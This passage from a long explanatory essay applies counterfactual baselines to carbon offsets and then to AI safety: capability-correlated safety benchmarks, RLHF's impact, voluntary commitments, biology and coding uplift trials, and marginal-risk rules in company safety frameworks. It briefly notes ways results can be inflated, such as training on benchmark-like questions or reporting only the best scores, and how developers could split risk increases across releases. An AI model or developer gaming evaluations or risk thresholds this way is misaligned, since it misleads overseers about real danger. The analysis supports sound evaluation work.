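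One such pair dates from 2011. A 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, received CDM support. A 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away at Surajbari was built without it, on a site where each megawatt would yield about 5% less power and the nearest substation was three miles farther away.

By this test, 257 of the 476 farms did not need the credits, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind. The figure is a lower bound because the method catches only the blatant cases. It could miss a small, windy farm that needed no help if there was no weaker unsubsidized farm nearby. The CDM was worse than a lottery at avoiding farms that did not need credits. Calel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, who wanted projects that contributed most to development and so tended to favour large farms on good sites.

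Whoever built at Surajbari may have had a private advantage, such as cheap finance, that the Jangi developer lacked. Calel and colleagues tested for this by repeating the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, among other checks. They concluded that a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it correlated almost perfectly with both the need for credits and the CDM's decisions. The remaining farms could in principle have made up the loss, but only if each of their credits had cut emissions by 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

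Selection can also depend on how fast a company is growing. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, found that Chinese firms increased their emissions by 49% after starting a Clean Development Mechanism project. In their model, 35 of the 49 percentage points arose because faster-growing firms were the ones that took part, and only 14 because the projects helped firms grow. Additionality applies to harms as well as benefits, so the projects should be blamed only for the 14 points.

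### The savings left out of the paperwork

Badgley and Chay's more recent study, *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects*, used only the developers' own documents and government statistics. Published by the non-profit CarbonPlan in April 2026, it examined 74 Chinese projects that capture methane from pig manure and burn it. Many use the gas to power or heat the farms. In 49 cases, the developer's financial case for needing credits left out the money this would save.

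For each of these projects, Badgley and Chay compared the extra revenue the developer claimed to need with the missing savings. One project covers eight farms in Guangdong. Its developer expected to sell 19.80 million yuan of fertilizer a year and wrote that the project would pay for itself if those sales rose by 17.46%, a shortfall of 3.46 million yuan a year. The farms raise about 914,000 pigs and spend 14.07 yuan on electricity for each, or 12.86 million yuan a year. The new generators could supply all of that electricity. Even if the farms used a fifth of the generators' output, they would save more than the shortfall.

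On this test, 18 of the 74 projects did not need credits. They are larger than average and account for 5.95 million of the 19.2 million credits expected each year, or 31%. With newer government data the share was 28%, but nine projects changed category, so the overall share is more reliable than the result for any one farm. No project stated exactly how much of its energy would replace energy the farm would otherwise buy. If farms used little of it, the estimated share would be too high.

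The manure study also supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the wind study. Calel and colleagues found less attractive wind farms that somebody had built. Badgley and Chay show that the developers' stated reason for needing credits doesn't hold up, but businesses often pass up profitable investments, and some of these farms might never have installed the equipment without an offset company to arrange it.

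### How the types of project compare

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received about a fifth of credits issued to date. They estimate that 812 million of the 972 million credits covered did not represent real reductions and that about 16% did. Their measure, achieved reductions divided by credits issued, is the reciprocal of the over-crediting ratio.

| Type of project | Credits that were real |
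|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |

Probst and colleagues entered zero where studies had found no statistically significant effect, but those studies could have missed a small effect. For Chinese wind, the underlying study found no sign that farms with CDM money were less viable than farms without it. That is good evidence of weak screening, but it doesn't establish that every farm would have gone ahead without the money. The industrial gas figures come from only a handful of plants.

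The causes of error also differ. With cookstoves, much of the error comes from developers' assumptions about how people use them. In one Indian trial, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 randomly chosen households out of 187 and found no significant drop in firewood use. Two-fifths of the households with new stoves also kept using their old ones. Most crediting methods rely on occasional surveys, in which people may tell the developer what they think the developer wants to hear.

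All these studies examine whether a project cut emissions directly. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) models the effects on the rest of the economy. In many of its scenarios, even a project that would not have existed without credits reduces total emissions by less than claimed, because prices change and other producers respond. Projects can also be under-credited. When the credit price rises, the owner of a wind farm that would have existed anyway may cut maintenance downtime, and conventional accounting misses the extra clean power.

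### Paid to make more of the gas

HFC-23 scores best in the table, and it is also the best-known scandal. The gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and a factory has little reason to destroy it unless someone pays or the law requires it, so the destruction was probably additional. But the gas warms the planet so strongly that destroying one tonne earned thousands of credits, as Lambert Schneider told Scientific American in *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. These credits could be worth much more than the refrigerant.

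Under the rules, all the gas a factory produced counted as gas it would otherwise have released. A factory could therefore raise its baseline by producing more, which gave it a perverse incentive to add to the problem the scheme was meant to solve. Suppose a factory would have released 100 tonnes a year without the scheme. Once credits are available, it produces 150 tonnes, destroys them all and claims a saving of 150. The true saving is 100 tonnes, or 67% of the claim.

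According to Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, the CDM had basic safeguards, aimed mainly at keeping the baselines for these projects realistic. They did not work well enough. Probst and colleagues report that two factories produced less waste gas in periods when they could not claim credits for it. In Russia, which sold credits under a sister scheme, factories abruptly increased their waste gas when more gas began to earn more credits. Production of SF6 waste reached 85 times the standard international estimate, which is why that gas scores so much lower in the table.

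The overall damage is less certain than the behaviour itself. The CDM rules also denied credit for some real destruction of HFC-23, and at least one economic analysis found that this uncredited destruction nearly offset the excess credit. Regulators could respond more easily than with wind farms, by banning the use of credits from a few identifiable factories.

### Why ordinary subsidies get away with it

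Salzman and Weisbach think critics hold offsets to a standard that almost no other policy meets. Since 1986, a US tax credit has helped finance about 3 million homes for people on low incomes. Developers would surely have built some of them anyway, but nobody has to prove that each building depended on the credit. The same is true of tax credits for clean electricity, and of Medicare, which insures many older people who would have bought insurance themselves. Tax lawyers have names for the problem, such as "windfalls" and "buying the base". Governments mostly use rough filters, such as an income limit for tenants, or accept the waste.

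They argue that offsets seem different largely because people describe a non-additional offset as a polluter's broken promise and a non-additional housing credit as an inefficiency. But if the government sets out to house a certain number of people and pays for homes that would have existed anyway, it also misses its target, leaving some people without a home.

This is persuasive about targets but less so about harm. If a housing credit goes to a building that would have existed anyway, the public has lost money but has as many homes as before. If a regulated power company buys a worthless offset and uses it to exceed its quota, emissions are higher than they would have been without the programme. Calel and colleagues estimate the excess emissions from Indian wind credits at 28 million tonnes, assuming buyers used the credits this way. A worthless offset may not raise emissions if a company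 buys it voluntarily, because the company might have emitted just as much without it. A full accounting would therefore need a counterfactual for the buyer as well as the seller.

AI safety work can resemble either case. A grant for research that someone else would have done wastes money and perhaps a researcher's time. If a company cites the same research as a reason to release a more dangerous model, the claim works like an offset, and over-crediting does more harm.

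### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether improvement on safety benchmarks was separate from the general improvement of language models. They recorded dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put the tests on a common scale. They then calculated a capability score for each model, using the weighted average that captured the most variation among models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Finally, they checked how closely the ranking of models by capability score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

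Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. More capable models tended to do better on tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Resistance to jailbreaks did not follow this pattern, and more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of hazardous knowledge. These correlations describe the models of 2024 and may not hold for later ones, but anyone with a table of scores can repeat the calculation.

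A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something that matters, since a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer to rely on, but it is hard to tell how much of an improvement to credit to safety work. Suppose a company's new model scores 85 on a safety benchmark and its previous model scored 70. Across the industry, each extra point of capability goes with 6 more points on the benchmark, and the new model is 2 points more capable. From that trend alone, we would expect a score of 70 + (2 × 6) = 82. So 12 of the 15 points would be expected anyway, and the other 3 might be an additional effect of safety work. If they are, a company that credited all 15 to its safety team would overstate the team's effect fivefold.

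If a model scores 3 points above the trend on a benchmark, the safety measure may not be the cause. A gap of 3 is unremarkable if models typically score 4 points above or below the trend. The company might have trained on questions like those in the benchmark, or reported only the best of its results on ten benchmarks. A change made for reasons other than safety, such as cleaner training data, could also have helped.

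The residual can also understate the effect of safety work. If the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training, as they may, the trend already includes some of that training's effect, and subtracting the trend removes it. A forest study has the same problem if its control land benefited from the project being studied. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so adjusting for capability hides their effect.

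### Would someone else have done it?

The best-known technique of that kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model then learns to produce answers the second model rates highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method could work with modern neural networks. Several of them were safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used RLHF to turn raw language models into usable assistants.

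Safety researchers developed this method years before it had a large market, which supports giving them credit for it. But other researchers had been training machines on human judgements since at least 2009, and the commercial motive soon became very strong. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with this method to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. At least one company would probably have found such a gain before long.

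In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano argued that RLHF research had done little to speed up AI progress, partly because simpler methods such as imitating good examples work nearly as well, and partly because others had growing reason to develop it themselves. He still thought the research worthwhile, since researchers could study harder problems once the basic method was in place. Critics replied that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, and that the investment that followed left less time to solve those harder problems.

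Each side needs a counterfactual and must use the same one for benefits and harms. If the method would have arrived at the same time anyway, safety researchers deserve neither credit for better-behaved assistants nor blame for the investment boom. If they brought it forward by two years, they are responsible for two years of each. The date when someone else would have developed the method is probably the most important unknown in the dispute, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Evaluators can compare many similar wind farms, some built with outside help and some without, but they have no large set of similar inventions developed with and without help from safety researchers.

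### Keeping a promise and changing behaviour

Voluntary commitments raise the same question. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI kept its promise when it tested later models, but that alone is no evidence that the promise changed anything.

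Compliance is the extent to which a company did what it promised. The effect of the commitment is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without promising. Suppose one company promises to test five models and tests all five, as it would have done anyway. It complied fully, but its commitment had no effect. Another company promises to test ten models and tests six, but would have tested only two without the promise. Its commitment led it to test four more models, even though it broke its promise.

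Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. Such scores help hold companies to their word, but a high score may reflect adverse selection, because a promise is easiest for a company that already does what it promises.

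A commitment may still have an effect when a company was already doing what it promised. A company that tested its models in 2023 might have dropped the practice later under pressure from competitors, and a public promise gives staff something to cite when they object. In that case the commitment prevents a decline, but comparing the company's conduct before and after would show no change.

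## The control group in AI uplift studies

An uplift study gives an AI model to some people and withholds it from others to measure how much the model changes what people can do. Researchers recruit stand-ins for the users they are worried about, such as amateurs who might try to make a biological weapon. They assign each person at random to work with or without the model and set everyone the same tasks. Someone who doesn't know which people had the model marks the results, and the difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Researchers can't make this comparison for the White House commitments, because they can't observe 2023 without them.

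As in the Ugandan villages, random assignment makes the control group a fair baseline. But control groups always have some tools, and a study measures uplift only relative to those tools. Suppose 5% of novices can finish a task with a textbook, 15% with a search engine, and 25% with a search engine and a chatbot. If the control group has the search engine, the measured uplift from the chatbot would be 10 percentage points. If it has only the textbook, the measured uplift would be 20 points, half of which come from the search engine.

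Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures what it adds to autocomplete. Some studies allow the control group basic internet search, and others give it different software or access to human experts. Two trials of the same model can therefore correctly report different uplifts.

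### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on work of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocol, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included items they did not need.

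The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia and scientific databases, and could read online forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results, as well as email and messaging, so that nobody could ask friends for help. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The trial therefore measured what models without those classifiers add to an internet without AI.

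All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups, so the staff who tested them could not tell whose they were. The researchers lowered one threshold for success after the sessions had ended but before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

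The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### Why this does not show that AI made no difference

Only nine people finished. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval is also wide, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely.

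An outcome that requires several successes in a row is hard to study because so few people reach it. Suppose that 40% of novices succeed at each of three tasks without AI and 50% do so with it, and that the tasks are independent. Then 6.4% of novices without AI (0.4³) and 12.5% of those with it (0.5³) would finish all three, or about five people compared with ten in groups of this size. AI would have roughly doubled the odds of finishing, but Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

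The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, and people with AI finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

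The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people with AI than without it had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who starts well tends to be ahead at every later step too. Overall, the evidence suggests that mid-2025 models probably gave novices some help in the laboratory, but probably not a great deal.

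### Predictions made before the trial

Hong and colleagues had assumed much higher success rates when they chose the trial's size. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) also predicted the result.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
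| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The forecast ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial did not refute it. But the trial is good evidence that the gain was smaller than the 15 points the forecasters expected. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the numbers who finished, runs from about −10 to +7 points. Much of the forecasters' error came from overestimating the control group, which did only about half as well as they had predicted.

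Without a control group, the researchers might have compared the 5.2% of AI users who finished to the forecast of 12% for people without AI, and concluded that AI more than halved the success rate. The same kind of mistake inflated forest baselines, although here it would have made the effect look worse instead of better.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a research organization that tests AI models, argues that having predictions on record made the result much more informative. Without them, people could have said afterwards that they had never expected novices to benefit. The result surprised most experts, and several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat in response. The trial also gave later studies a measured success rate for novices without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

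### Novices at a screen

The other large study of the same period seems to contradict the first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group again had internet access but no AI. According to the paper's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

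That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of one to four. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. The effect is still large, though it varied from test to test.

| Test | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
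|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The two studies most likely differ so much because of their tasks. Both gave people much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both control groups did badly, at about 5% and 6.6%. When a model correctly answers a question on a screen, the user only has to recognize and submit the answer, whereas a user in a laboratory still has to keep the cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

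Physical skill is only part of the explanation. Assembling DNA in the laboratory involved a good deal of work on paper, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it. The studies also defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each question or task separately, whereas a participant in the laboratory trial had to complete three tasks in turn to count as a success.

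Zhang and colleagues' evidence also has weaknesses. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without AI. The researchers can therefore compare each person's results under both conditions, but ten people may not be typical of novices. Another 47 people, with some programming experience, did the coding and longer problems, usually one each.

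Long-Form Virology is the exception in the table. The researchers gave both groups the published paper that described the method they needed, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. They suspect that supplying the paper caused this, although some models refused to help and participants were missing part of the instructions. If they are right, much of the uplift in problems of this kind comes from finding the right source, and the measured uplift would be smaller if the control group had a good librarian's help.

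The measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts who had the internet but no AI, and 15 to 30 minutes for each question, scored 22.2%. Novices with AI scored 22.6 points higher than novices without it, but only 5.5 points higher than the experts. Which comparison matters depends on whether the worry is that more people will be able to do something dangerous, or that somebody will be able to do something no expert can.

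Both studies cover models from mid-2025. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test with no human involved. That is about twice what novices scored with the earlier models, so neither study shows how much help a novice would get today.

### Ratios and percentage points

A ratio depends heavily on how well the control group did. In each row of this table, AI helps 10 more people in every 100 succeed.

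| Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 95% | 10 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Headline writers could call the first row a threefold increase and the second a 20% increase. In the last row, the odds of success more than triple, but the chance of success rises by only about a tenth. Readers should therefore not treat an odds ratio as a risk ratio, although the two are close when success is rare.

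The two biology studies have different ratios mostly because their control groups performed so differently. In the cell-growing task, AI raised the success rate by 13.5 points from the control group's 55.3%, a ratio of 1.25. In the computer-based study, it raised accuracy by about 12 points from the control group's 5%, a ratio of about 3.5. The gain in points was slightly larger in the laboratory, although that estimate is less certain and growing cells is only one part of making a virus.

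For judging risk, the gain in percentage points is usually more useful than the ratio, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. If 200 people attempt a task, a rise from 5% to 15% produces 20 more successes, and so does a rise from 50% to 60%. A small gain can still be dangerous. A rise of one point, from 0.1% to 1.1%, increases successes per thousand attempts from one to eleven, and the laboratory trial could not have detected a gain that small. If a study reports both groups' success rates, readers can calculate both the gain and the ratio, but they can't calculate the gain from the ratio alone.

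### How the comparison can fail

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, who described several ways a trial can go wrong even after random assignment. Their experience covers 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so researchers at these companies may see the problems differently.

One is contamination, which occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. An interviewee noted that this is much harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. If a share *c* of the control group uses AI as effectively as the treated group does, then

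measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift.

Contamination, in which people in the control group use AI, tends to make AI look less helpful than it is. If the true uplift is 15 points and a fifth of the control group cheats, the study will report 12 points. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that people used AI outside the study's platform, but most of those who took the written tests worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, which the laboratory trial used, and an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

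The treatment can also change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to answer, because the company had updated it, and the earlier version was no longer available. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair. But the result is an average over a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them. A company could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers until they finish.

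The results of an uplift study also depend on users' skill, because the study measures what people achieve with a model, which may be much less than the model makes possible. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2% while novices using models scored 25.3%, so many novices would have scored higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model.

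An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that people confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. A trial with novices measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the second. More practice might help less than expected, though. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

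Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect the results. People without AI might resent not having it and try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift, or people with AI might trust it too much and stop checking its answers. The two groups in the laboratory trial reported similar levels of effort and frustration, which is some evidence that the control group had not given up.

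Finally, each trial tests only a few of the routes to a harmful result. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory, so they could not measure whether AI helps someone obtain either. They also simplified the DNA assembly. AI that provides no uplift on one route may still provide some on another, and a large uplift on one step may not matter if a later step is too hard for nearly everyone. A policymaker who reads "no significant uplift" needs to know which steps the researchers tested.

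### When people refuse to work without AI

A control group also needs people who are willing to be in it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in its experiments on programmers. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. (The name "uplift study" is a slight misnomer, since AI can also make people slower.)

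METR began a second experiment that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own software projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helped.

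More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

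A study underestimates the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If the developer holds back half of the 40, the average saving in the experiment drops to 20%. If the developer holds back all 40, it drops to 10%, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the missing tasks.

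Developers who would lose the most by working without AI are the most likely to stay out of the study, which shrinks the measured effect. The bias ran the other way in the carbon programmes, where the owners who gave up least were the most eager to join and so inflated the claims. METR notes that the problem involved a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and that it had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It still considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become.

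The experiment had other faults. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make unaided work look faster than it is. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long any one task had taken.

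METR is considering running shorter experiments with better pay, or giving all developers the same tasks so that they can't hold any back. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more AI enthusiasts might refuse to join.

Even a willing control group may become harder to interpret as people get used to AI. One of METR's developers compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who has lost the habit of working unaided may do worse than a similar person who never had AI. A trial with such people would measure the effect of losing AI now, which could be larger than the original benefit of gaining it. This bias would run opposite to the one METR describes, and there seems to be no good estimate of its size.

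### What developers' own trials compare

Only some of the tests AI companies use to judge uplift have had a control group. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial of AI help with biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. Groups this small can reveal only large differences. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

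Anthropic ran further uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and another on catastrophic biology scenarios. In the virology trial, according to the online summary *Section 2*, the control group scored an average of 0.27 and the best group with AI averaged 0.68. People using the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using an older model, Opus 4.6. Because the trial included both kinds of comparison, readers can see the total uplift and how much the newest model added to it.

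The cards from the autumn of 2026 rely more on judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods but describes no group that worked without AI. Experts used the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search". The baseline is therefore each expert's guess at what a textbook or a search would have provided. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which suggests that people can disagree widely when they have to imagine the comparison.

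Anthropic also had five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, devise a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist, and all five had the model. The specialists scored only slightly higher, and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may well be true, but the exercise can't show that the model was responsible, because nobody measured the gap between specialists and generalists working without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

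Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, summarizes its biology results mainly by reporting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. To estimate how much more Opus 5.5 helps than a search engine does, a reader would have to add that difference to an estimate for Mythos 5.1 that was made without a control group.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimate in November that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but METR found in its first experiment that developers' own estimates of how much AI had sped them up could be quite unreliable. The increase from 8.4 days to 15 could mean that the newer model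 saves more time, or that the teams wrote longer reports because the model made it easy and would have settled for something simpler without it.

Companies have reasons to run fewer controlled trials. Anthropic already restricts these models because it treats them as able to help people make known biological weapons, so a trial that confirmed this would change little. It says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A company typically has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and planning its release. The senior author who wrote about it for METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check the quicker tests.

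Doing without a control group is harder to justify when a company decides that a model has *not* crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon, mainly because it had few original ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. Reviewers can observe these faults without a control group, but they need one to measure how much faster or further a team gets with the model despite them. Anthropic could start to measure this by asking a few similar teams to attempt the same tasks without the model, some for 16 hours and some for the 15 days that the graders guessed.

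## Which world a new model is compared with

In the two large biology trials, the control groups had the internet but no AI. Outside a trial, someone who can't get a company's newest model can usually use an older one or a rival's. A company deciding whether to release a model has to choose which of these situations to compare the release with, and that choice can determine whether the model looks dangerous.

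Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists in the chosen comparison world. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, names the two main comparison worlds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, though the label is a little loose because GPT-4 came out in March of that year. A post-AI baseline is the present world, including the most dangerous models already available.

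### Five small steps

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI, and five releases by various developers each raise that chance by 2 percentage points.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Points added to the previous release | Points added to the pre-AI world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | | |
| First | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 11% | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 | 8 |
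| Fifth | 15% | 2 | 10 |

Each developer can truthfully report an increase of 2 points, yet the attacker's chance of success has tripled. The relative increase shrinks from 40% for the first release to 15% for the fifth. A rule against adding more than 3 points to what is already available would allow all five releases, while a rule against going more than 5 points above the pre-AI baseline would block the third.

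Developers can also get around the first rule by splitting an increase across several releases. A model that adds 4 points breaks the rule, but two successive models that add 2 points each do not, and the attacker ends up with the same help. Regulators could instead limit how fast the risk rises each year across all developers, but to enforce that limit, they would have to measure every release against the same fixed starting point.

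A moving baseline is sometimes reasonable. The scanners that lowered the Log4Shell jailbreak's rating to zero on Anthropic's severity scale also help people fix the flaw, so the lower rating partly reflects a safer world. If a rival's chatbot starts helping people make weapons, the marginal risk of the next chatbot also falls, even though nobody is safer.

### What companies have written about rivals

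By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous and what protection it then needs. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its 2023 policy mentioned rivals only in connection with an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the company added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

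Anthropic went further when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It may go ahead even when it judges the risk from the industry's models to be high, partly on the ground that other companies' systems "unavoidably" pose much of that risk. It must then explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission.

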